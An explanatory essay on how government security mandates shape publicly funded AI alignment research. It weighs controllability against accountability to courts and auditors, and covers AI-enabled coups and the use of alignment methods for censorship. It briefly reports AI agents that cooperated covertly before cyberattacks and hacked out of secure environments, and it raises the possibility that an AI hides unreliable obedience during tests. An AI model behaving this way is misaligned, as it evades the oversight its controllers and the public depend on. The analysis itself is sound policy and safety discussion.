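# How state interests shape government-funded AI alignment research

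## How a government mandate reaches an alignment grant

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Companies and charities paid for much of the early work, and governments now fund it too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on them. It opened a £15 million international alignment fund in July 2025, the AI news outlet Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. In June 2026 two American agencies, one of them military, launched AI Forge, which pays universities to work on AI for national security.

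A public body's mandate is the set of purposes that a law, a minister or an executive order has given it, and it spends money to serve those purposes. Several of the bodies that now fund alignment research have a mandate to protect national security, which gives them a reason to want AI that the state can reliably command. Citizens also have an interest in finding out how the state uses AI and in imposing consequences when it uses AI badly. Research can serve either interest or both. People disagree about whether security mandates shift research toward command and away from accountability. Judging that requires knowing what the research consists of and where a funder can influence it.

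### What the researchers work on

Intent alignment means making an AI system try to do what the person or body instructing it wants. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". Because this definition depends on what the system tries to do, a system that misreads a rule while attempting to apply it is still aligned, and so is one that carries out a cruel instruction exactly.

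Somebody also has to decide whose intentions or values an AI system should be aligned with. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that these can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Most working definitions leave this open. The UK government, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes alignment as steering AI systems "to reliably act as we intend them to", without saying who "we" are. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, scientists still cannot tell what goals today's systems have, if any, so much current work aims only to make AI behave "as intended".

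Interpretability research aims to show what happens inside a model and why it gave a particular output. This is difficult because today's models store what they learn from data in a huge set of numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers.

Control research addresses the possibility that alignment has failed. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI distinguishes the alignment problem of designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions from the control problem of preventing such actions even when a system does attempt them. Typical control tools are sandboxes, which restrict what a system can access, and monitors, which raise an alarm or cut the system off. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF), uses the word "control" more broadly. In *AI Forge*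 (2026), DARPA defines it as all techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which includes much of what others call alignment. In either sense, control research increases controllability, the degree to which those running a system can direct, limit, correct or stop it.

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to behave as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. The best-known attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with something its developer meant it to refuse. Singapore AISI cites a 2025 study that gathered more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems then in use.

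Evaluation means testing a system's abilities, weaknesses or behaviour, before or after release. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give testers versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that they can see what the underlying model can do.

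### Who gives the orders and who checks

Suppose a ministry runs an AI system that screens disability benefit claims. The ministry is the controller, the body that gives the system its orders. The system refuses a claim, the claimant goes to court, and the judge asks why. The court is an overseer, a body outside the controller's chain of command that can check the controller.

The ministry wants a system that applies its rules, resists claimants who word their forms to fool it, and stops when something goes wrong. All the research described above helps with that. The court, however, has to learn which version of the system ran on the day, what instructions the ministry had given it, which facts in the claim determined the decision, and whether similar claimants fared better. If the ministry had told the system to treat one district's claims with extra suspicion, better intent alignment would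 only make the system do so more reliably. An interpretability tool might expose the practice, provided someone other than the ministry can use it.

An official inside the ministry who reviews the system's refusals is not an overseer in this sense, however careful she is, because she answers to the same minister. In technical writing, though, "human oversight" often means this kind of supervision, in which a person who runs the system watches what it does. UK AISI, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, wants AI that "remains under human oversight and control", which could mean oversight by a judge or by a system operator. For AI Forge, the NSF more specifically wants AI that is "understandable to its operators".

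### The main funders

| Body | Country | Parent department | Sum | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, through the Alignment Project | Britain | Science, Innovation and Technology | Over £27m, private money included | Advanced AI that is safe, reliable and beneficial to society |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), through Safeguarded AI | Britain | Science, Innovation and Technology | £59m | Technical safeguards for advanced AI |
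| DARPA and NSF, through AI Forge | United States | War (formerly Defense) for DARPA; NSF is an independent agency | Up to $1.5m per project in the first cycle | Breakthroughs in AI for national security |
| CAISSI | United States | Commerce | $10m a year, for all its work | Testing and research to harness and secure commercial AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development | Up to C$1m toward the Alignment Project | Canadian research on alignment |

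The British total comes from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and the Canadian contribution comes from CIFAR. The AI Forge cap, which excludes computing costs, comes from *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform. CAISSI is mainly a tester and an adviser to AI Forge. Garance Burke of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget.

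The Alignment Project is only partly a state fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies also back it, so a slant in what it pays for could have come from a company as easily as from a ministry. The field is also small enough that one government's preferences can change what a good share of the researchers do next. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, while the Alignment Project opened with the equivalent of $20 million.

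### Five places where a mandate can act

Five stages connect a minister's purpose to a researcher's result: the mission, the call for proposals, the selection, the grant terms and the use of the results. Bias toward the controller takes a different form at each stage.

The mission is the funder's standing list of tasks. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assess the AI systems of rival states, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. None of its listed tasks concerns how American agencies use AI on Americans. The mission is tilted towards the state because it covers threats to the state but not the state's own misuse of AI. A weapons-testing office need not also do the work of a court, so a narrow mission is a problem only if no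 other body has both the task of filling the gap and the money to do it.

The funder turns its mission into research questions in a call for proposals. People who help write those questions influence the research before any scientist applies. DARPA drew on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other government participants. One way to check for bias is to look at who is supposed to use the finished work. If a call repeatedly names operators and commanders as users, but never courts, auditors or legislatures, applicants will design for operators and commanders.

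Reviewers then select which applications to fund. UK AISI received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether others can act on the results, and whether the team can deliver. Each funder in the coalition may also apply its own. In AI Forge, a Governing Council picks the teams, and the programme's government sponsors include the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm. Selection would be tilted if the people who will control the AI judged the applications, or if proposals earned points for being useful only to those people. Selection is probably the hardest step to check from outside, because funders rarely publish the proposals they reject and researchers may not submit ones they expect the funder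 to dislike.

A researcher who takes a grant accepts the funder's terms on who may take part, who owns the work, when the funder pays and when the team may publish. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, so it has regular chances to ask for changes. AI Forge lets only US citizens and permanent residents lead a project. The most worrying terms are a veto over publication, a long delay before it, or rights that the government keeps for itself. AI Forge is less restrictive on ownership. GovSignals tells applicants to release their results under permissive open-source licences, which would let a critic of the Pentagon reuse the code as freely as the Pentagon can.

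A government mandate can also affect what happens to the results. In *Grants*, UK AISI tells applicants to its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme, that their research could inform real model testing and advice on AI policy. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA tells AI companies that the university research will advance the readiness of future national security systems. If state interests bias this last step, the agencies get the findings early and the overseers get them late or never. This can happen even to quite neutral research. CAISSI, for example, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, as Burke reported in November 2026.

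These steps can have opposing effects. A military programme with open licences may equip a court better than a civilian programme that never releases its results. A security mission or a single worrying clause is therefore little basis for judging a programme, and it helps to have a way of judging the finished research.

### Could an overseer use it without asking?

One test is whether an overseer could use the finished result without the controller's consent. An overseer with an enforceable court order does not need consent, because the controller has to comply, but an overseer who can only make a request does.

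A mechanism for steering a running system, or for cutting off its access to other software, clearly fails the test because only whoever runs the system can use it. A method for exposing a public chatbot's weaknesses through ordinary questions clearly passes, since a journalist with an account can apply it.

Interpretability is harder. A grant might pay for a tool that reads a model's internal activity as it handles a benefit claim, to show which facts weighed most in the refusal. The team might publish the code for anyone to download. But to explain the refusal in the court case, an expert would also need the claimant's file, the ministry's instructions to the system, and the model's weights.

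If the ministry rents a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, the court's expert has the tool but no model to run it on. She must ask the ministry or the company for access, and either can refuse unless she has the legal power to compel it.

If the ministry chose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the expert can start the same afternoon. But if the ministry has trained the model further on its own records, her copy differs from the one that refused the claim, and she still needs the ministry's version and its instructions.

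Finally, suppose a statute entitles the national auditor to inspect any model a ministry uses, along with the weights, instructions and case files. The auditor can then run the tool on the closed model as well, even if the ministry objects. The code is identical in all three situations, but the test result changes from no to a partial yes to yes.

Researchers report the same about outside testing in general. Singapore AISI describes an academic consensus that deeper access to models and to the organisations behind them allows more third-party scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide this access while protecting the developer's secrets. In the same document, it reports that some technically possible arrangements have not been put in place. Open-weight models are easier to study, but it estimates that they trail the best closed models by three to twelve months. An overseer without legal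 powers is therefore likely to be weakest where the state runs the newest closed systems.

Interpretability grants can improve accountability, but they can also produce tools for commanders. For this kind of research, rules about access may matter more than the choice of topic.

The test is limited because it measures who can use a result, not who gains by it. Robustness work that stops strangers from extracting claimants' medical records from the benefit system fails the test because only the ministry can install it, even though it leaves the claimants better off. A court may also have the right to run a tool but no one who knows how.

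## The case that controllable AI serves citizens

The case for security-minded funding starts from the idea that research only an operator can use may still protect everyone else. It consists of four arguments: an AI that nobody can steer endangers everyone; ministers can be accountable only for systems that somebody can direct; an elected government has a better claim than a company to direct powerful AI; and tools for inspecting AI help courts as well as military commanders. These arguments differ in strength, and a person can accept some while rejecting others.

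### An AI that nobody can steer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had been communicating with one another beforehand. Agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

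That November, UK AISI directors de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also said there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

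An AI that escapes its developer's control harms people whether or not they trust their government, so even citizens who deeply distrust the state have a reason to want someone to be able to stop such a system. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article on the Labour Party news site LabourList, says governments have a right and a responsibility to protect citizens from these systems.

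Alignment research may need public funding even though companies want products that work. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects market pressure alone to produce too little safety work. He gives his reasons in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, a 2025 essay on his blog, Windows On Theory: companies race to be first to market, the worst failures are rare and slow to appear, and society bears the harm. A reader of the essay proposed that the US defence department do its own alignment research, which would add to the total without taking money from the companies' other work. Barak agreed that government research would be useful. But he compared safety to software security, which is hard to add once a product exists, and concluded that safety researchers need to work with the people building the systems. His view supports government funding but counts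 somewhat against a defence laboratory working on its own.

The danger is real, but control research is not the only possible response. The LabourList article uses the danger to argue for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, and they want limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. If they are right, research on steering AI can keep it safe only up to some level of capability, and a state needs the power to ban systems beyond it. Supporters of the research can fairly answer that powerful models already exist and that enforcing any limit would require good evaluations.

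The argument also leaves open who should control AI, and an AI that follows instructions is still dangerous when the wrong people control it. Burnham told MPs that AI tools had probably enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits. Nothing suggests that those tools disobeyed the attackers.

### Control before accountability

Suppose the court finds that the ministry's AI system for screening disability claims treats one district's claimants with extra suspicion, and orders the ministry to end the practice. If the ministry cannot change the system, the judgment achieves nothing, and the minister can truthfully tell parliament that nobody decided on the practice and nobody knows how to end it. Courts and parliaments impose consequences on people to change how they act, but those people can change an AI system's behavior only if the system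 responds to them. On this view, a funder that pays for controllability is paying for something every overseer will later need.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers that is otherwise quite critical of the government, supports the underlying principle that responsibility should go with control. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it objects that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often in a poor position to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to sit with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

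I think most lawyers would say that accountability requires less control than the argument implies, because the law already holds people responsible for things they cannot fully control.

A minister could answer for choosing to run an unpredictable system, just as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for its bite because she chose to keep it. Supporters of controllable AI would reasonably object that punishing the minister afterwards does little for claimants while the system is still refusing their claims. To address this, the court needs a ministry that can switch the system off, correct it and find out what it did, which doesn't require a system that obeys every instruction.

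Control is also not enough to protect citizens. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that affect ethnic minorities most, flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and recognises faces in public places without consent. People often do not know that AI has been used on them, and gaps between regulators leave some of them with no redress. A camera network can recognise faces exactly as its operator wishes while the people walking past get no notice and have nobody to complain to, and making the system more controllable would not change that. If a government pays for control now and postpones notice, records and redress, ministers get a more useful system in the meantime with very little benefit to claimants.

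### Barak's faithful and obedient machines

Barak's essay combines control with honesty, which makes its argument stronger than one for obedience alone. He assumes that researchers can solve what he calls technical alignment, which he defines by two properties. First, the AI follows the principles, regulations and instructions it receives, in intent as well as wording, and has no other goal. Second, people can question it, read its written reasoning or examine its internals, and get a faithful account of what it observed, did and chose. Barak does not require the AI to love humanity or to be incapable of harm. He considers intelligence and obedience independent, so a system could be far more intelligent than any person and remain a tool.

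Barak expects engineers to approach this ideal gradually, as they did in cryptography, where a longer key makes a successful attack exponentially less likely. Nobody yet knows whether extra computing power will improve the reliability of alignment as steeply. One commenter doubted the starting assumption, arguing that an AI can be able to follow instructions and still not do so reliably, and that it may hide the difference during tests. Barak conceded that the essay does not justify his optimism on this point.

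Windows On Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues for obedient AI over AI with moral aims of its own. Countries and companies run on long, detailed rules rather than a few moral axioms, with courts to settle the contradictions, and the post proposes that AI work the same way. An AI that reasoned from abstract principles might conclude that a benevolent AI dictatorship would be best for humanity. People also trust doctors and lawyers partly because they keep to a code of conduct even when they believe breaking it would serve the greater good.

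Barak wants an AI to obey its rules sensibly rather than literally. Where the rules run out, it should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, and it should turn to higher values only to fill those gaps. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants an AI that could find such a loophole but would be reasonable enough not to use it.

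Barak acknowledges that his approach rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. It also rules out an AI version of John Brown, the American who took up arms against slavery when abolitionists were a minority. Barak accepts this because he wants humans to write the rules and to decide when to change or break them.

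That leaves much to human institutions, and *Machines of Faithful Obedience* proposes some safeguards. Humans should stay involved in high-stakes decisions and not just approve what the AI recommends. AI used in government should put the constitution and other laws ahead of its other instructions, which is a form of law-following AI. Its prompts and messages should be open to freedom of information requests. Barak worries about what would happen without such safeguards, because governments are unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak evidence of illegal spying, as Edward Snowden did at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

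By March 2026 Barak's worry had become more specific. In Windows On Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), he imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders open investigations into their political enemies. Each AI agent receives an ordinary instruction to audit one person. A human auditor might read the news at home and work out why that person was chosen, but an agent that exists only for the length of its task cannot. A rule that puts the law first does not help much here, because each audit looks lawful on its own. Barak argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance, and that companies should measure and track the risk of an AI-enabled takeover of democracy as they do the risk of bioweapons. Overseers would have to examine thousands of audits together, so someone outside the agency would need all the records.

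Barak writes that we could probe the AI and get faithful answers. The weak point of the argument is that "we" lumps together the body that controls the AI, such as a tax agency, and the body that reviews the controller, such as a court. An AI whose only goal is to obey will not talk to auditors if its controller tells it not to. Making the AI honest does not solve this, because it can refuse to answer without lying. A legislature has to give auditors access through a rule that ranks above the agency's orders, and make sure the rule is enforced. Barak seems to accept this. In Windows On Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), he expects that preventing a takeover by humans will depend more on human decisions than on how models behave.

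He is also an awkward ally for defence funders. He thinks society is more likely to keep its freedoms if AI develops first in the commercial sector, and he would rather see the most advanced systems used for finding cancer cures than for killer drones or mass surveillance. One can accept his argument for obedient AI without wanting a security agency to be the first body it obeys.

### Elected governments and companies

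Until 2023, only the companies that made new AI models tested them for safety. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told the governments and companies he had gathered at Bletchley Park that this must change, and Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes. His complaint still applies. In September 2026, a group of American organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, asked the US Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they accuse companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

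A company can write rules for its AI, but it has no mandate from the people who live under them. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* makes this criticism of Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. The document gives users no rights and has no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. Barak thinks the great merit of rules is that people can debate them, decide on them and then all follow them, even those who disagreed. He was praising OpenAI's published rules for its models, which include a revision process and a change log. His reasoning applies better to a parliament, because the public cannot vote out the people who edit a company's rules. Naughton (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The six principles of AI* and wants the democratic process to stay more powerful than the corporations. Some of the companies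 partly agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to have the authority to halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily.

The comparison does not always favour the government. In early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Here the company wanted tighter limits on state power than the elected government's minister did. The article argues that only Congress can put meaningful limits on government abuse of AI. Congress would have to change a permissive law. American authorities may lawfully buy commercially available information from data brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties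 group, pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). An agency could buy such data in bulk and have an AI analyse it without breaking that law.

The electoral argument is strongest when a legislature gives the directions in public and courts can enforce its decisions. It is weaker when an executive agency acts alone or in secret, and much weaker still where a government can ignore judges or tilt elections. Such a government has no better claim to give directions than a company does, and unlike a company, it has a police force. Largely for this reason, Barak considers a government's surveillance of its own people more serious than surveillance by companies.

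Supporters reply that a flawed democracy still gives people ways to object, through an opposition party, a judge or the next election, while a company's safeguards last only as long as its managers and investors want them. Anthropic could have given in to Hegseth, and no voter could have done anything about it. This seems to me a good reason to give legislatures the final say on AI.

Winning an election does not make a government's security staff good judges of what citizens need to know, so it is a weaker reason for letting a defence agency choose research questions.

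### Which humans must remain in control

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. He was responding mainly to the prospect of AI that builds better AI with little or no human involvement. Control by any human would address that threat, so it doesn't matter which humans are meant.

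In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape the future of AI. He proposes four guardrails for an agreement among the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he put control "at every level" first, ahead of transparency and verification, which matches the argument that controllability has to come before accountability.

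The checks all apply to developers. Under the guardrails, governments receive information, but no ministry has to disclose how it uses AI or let an independent expert examine that use. Two months before the statement, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had found that the law on AI was patchy and left some people without redress. That finding weakens the defence that other laws cover public bodies, though a defender could also say that the statement was about the most advanced models, which companies build.

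In British policy, "control" has also had a more national meaning. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called for Britain to gain more "control and leverage" over AI. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* links this goal to backing British technology companies and protecting national security. This kind of control belongs to the British state and is directed at foreign firms and governments more than at machines.

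Another difficulty is that the intended signatories, the G20 members, include China and Saudi Arabia, where voters cannot remove the government. A compact under which humans control AI would be as easy for an unelected government to sign as for an elected one. Burnham is also offering UK AISI's expertise to other countries. Methods for keeping AI under control work for whoever applies them, and British voters have no say over how another state uses them.

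President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Trump dismisses the international guardrails that Burnham wants, but a president with sole command of AI would satisfy the demand that humans remain in control, as would, at the extreme, the leader of an AI-enabled coup. Burnham's principle protects citizens from AI that has no operator, but their protection from the operator depends on his phrase "serving the public" and on courts and legislatures able to enforce it.

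### Tools that help both sides

One project in the British alignment fund could serve both operators and overseers. UK AISI is paying LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to develop a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses, another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks the sources of its web information and how far to trust them. An operator would want this record to catch errors, and in the benefits case, a judge could use it to see whether a refusal rested on the claimant's medical evidence or on an unreliable website.

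Barak suspects that the inner workings of AI are messy, and that any explanation simple enough to understand will therefore fail too often to be relied on for steering or monitoring a system. He still expects interpretability tools to be useful for building public trust and for diagnosis, such as finding out which of two training methods produces more deception. If he is right, interpretability may be more useful to overseers than to commanders, because an auditor can start from a clue that is only probably right and then demand the files, while a commander needs a system that works almost every time. A funder that cared mainly about reliable command might then spend less on interpretability than citizens would like.

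Monitoring tools serve citizens less well. Barak considers detecting misuse more important than training a model to refuse, and he favours checking customers' identities and investigating suspicious requests. But monitoring what an AI does for someone also reveals what that person asked for. In Windows On Theory, he acknowledges the tension with privacy and warns that AI embedded in daily life could make it much easier for governments to watch the population. He suggests that running AI on people's own devices may be part of the answer.

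Overseers gain little from access to a model if they cannot publish what they find. At the Liaison Committee, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The organisations behind the letter from ARI want audits to be compulsory and independent because, under voluntary openness, companies decide what to disclose. They were writing about companies, but a ministry that can choose its auditors or edit their findings presents the same problem.

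Classified work is the hardest case because, as Barak points out in Windows On Theory, secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect. He notes that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden. He proposes that companies that cannot report everything they find should at least be public about how they test for abuse.

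## The case that security funding favours those who command AI

Critics of security-led alignment research make two different complaints. Some argue that AI that reliably obeys its operators gives them power that other people may be unable to check. Others object that AI companies and AI safety organisations have begun to decide how much risk the public must accept, which is a job for legislatures and regulators. These critics would disagree about much else, including how capable AI is likely to become.

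### An AI that does whatever its operator wants

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, asks what would follow if researchers achieved intent alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything and can make scientific breakthroughs by itself. Such a system would give its operators enormous power. He argues that a monopoly on it could make them far more powerful than a nuclear-armed state is today.

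Friederich describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. An operator could use the AGI as a weapon, for instance by manipulating the people who control nuclear arsenals. A dictator could use it to watch the population, defeat foreign rivals and perhaps live much longer, which would postpone the struggle over who rules next. Or a dictator could give the AGI more and more authority to deal with opponents, until no human was in charge. Friederich calls each scenario extremely speculative, but he is much more confident that some serious misuse would happen eventually.

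Friederich bases that confidence on a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Misaligned AGI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger falls close to zero once people know how to align such systems and have done so. Aligned AGI creates a state risk, which lasts as long as the system exists. Its first operators may use it to reduce poverty and prevent pandemics, but their intentions can change, and other people will eventually replace them. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were, for illustration, 1% each year, the chance of at least one such abuse over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls. A society that kept improving its courts and audits could reduce the risk fast enough to keep the total low, so Friederich's conclusion depends on how well institutions improve.

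Friederich doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough. A democracy could restrict AGI to elected leaders and set rules for its use, much as it restricts weapons and secret files. But he compares an AGI aligned with a leader to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules. If the leader ignored the rules, other people would have to enforce them while the AGI helped the leader resist.

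Friederich's alternative is AGI that no individual can take over, with independence similar to that of a university or a constitutional court. To resist capture, it would need goals of its own, and he accepts that nobody can predict all of them. It might, for example, prefer people not to cluster in big cities. Many readers will find this more frightening than the problem it solves, since control research exists largely to stop AI from resisting people in pursuit of its own goals. Friederich leaves open whether aligned or misaligned AGI is the greater danger.

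Friederich points out that companies already want AI that does what its producer or operator intends, although a race between them could still lead to accidents. Barak, by contrast, expects the market to produce too little safety work. If Friederich is right, public money would add more by paying for AI that resists misuse by its operator, because operators have little reason to buy it. He also expects governments to bring AGI projects under public control as the security implications become clear, and he sees this as a reason for hope in democracies.

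### People who can refuse

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a leader could use obedient AI to take control of a country. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. A ruler whose AI can do these people's jobs no longer needs their consent and is much less vulnerable to strikes.

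In most coups, the plotters need fewer supporters than one might expect. On AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, and if nobody contradicts them, soldiers go along and the coup succeeds. Davidson thinks a plotter with the secret loyalty of 10% of an automated army could succeed if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military robots to stop when in doubt would therefore help the plotter in this case, even though it sounds safe.

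Forethought does not expect AI to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, because military and government systems will attract a lot of scrutiny. But it gives several reasons why these systems might become blindly loyal anyway. Leaders benefit from loyal systems even if they have no plans for a coup. The right behaviour is also hard to specify, particularly for a crisis in which a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. And in a war or pandemic, a government may deploy systems before anyone has checked them properly. In one scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power and have them trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

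South Korea's declaration of martial law in 2024 showed how much can depend on people who refuse to cooperate. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how several officers responded. The soldiers' helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times, starting at 22:46, because the callers would not clearly state the flights' purpose. The helicopters reached the assembly at 23:40, forty minutes later than they otherwise would have. The delay gave enough lawmakers time to get inside, and they called for an end to martial law at 01:02.

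Military lawyers also resisted. All seven members of one command's legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised the Army's 1st Corps that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the special forces, sent soldiers to parliament but said he then defied an order to drag lawmakers out, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives much of the credit to lower-ranking soldiers.

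South Korea's constitution let the assembly demand an end to martial law, but the demand had little effect unless people acted on it. In 1952 a president ignored a similar resolution, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 2024 many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Judges found former president Yoon guilty of leading an insurrection (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). He had appealed by April 2026, according to the American radio station WYSU (2026).

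Human refusal can be hard to recognise, even afterwards. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who received an order to remove lawmakers and told his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the assembly. In August 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reported that a special prosecutor had indicted him for his part in the insurrection. The prosecutor alleges that Cho had earlier sent troops towards the assembly with batons and did not immediately withdraw them. Cho's lawyers say he thought it was an unannounced drill and held the troops back on purpose. An earlier prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or a refusal and brought no charges.

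If an AI system had been clearing flights that night instead of Colonel Kim, and had put the martial law commander's orders above everything else, the helicopters would have arrived forty minutes earlier. If its top priority had been a rule that every flight must state its purpose, it would have refused, as Kim did, without needing an opinion about the constitution. Neither system has goals of its own, and research on making AI follow instructions reliably would improve both, so the danger lies mostly in which instructions a system ranks highest.

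Even the better system could be misled by callers who lied about their purpose, and Forethought expects AI to be easier to fool than people because it usually has less information about the situation. A person might carry out an order half-heartedly if it seemed wrong, but an AI built for reliability would not.

### How a censor could use alignment methods

An AI can serve the people who command it without being superhuman or carrying a weapon. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that everyday alignment methods are already useful for censorship and for manipulating what people believe. They examine the three stages at which developers shape a chatbot.

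Before training, developers filter the data. They may block certain websites, remove pages that contain listed words, or use another model to judge which pages to keep. They do this to keep out pornography and personal information, but the same methods could remove every account of a massacre. The finished model could not describe the massacre unless someone supplied the information later.

Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. In the best-known method, people compare possible answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. A government or company could choose only raters who share its ideology. Other methods replace the raters with written principles, which makes the model's values even easier to change, because someone only has to edit the principles and repeat the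 training.

Run-time controls act on a finished model while people use it. Developers place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and use filters to block certain questions or answers. Ball and Hackemann's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk said publicly that he would fix answers he disagreed with, and the changes that followed apparently came from edits to the system prompt. Some of the edits also led Grok to praise Hitler, seemingly by accident.

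Ball and Hackemann compare what a censor would need at each stage:

| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Run-time controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The training process | The model's weights | The running system |
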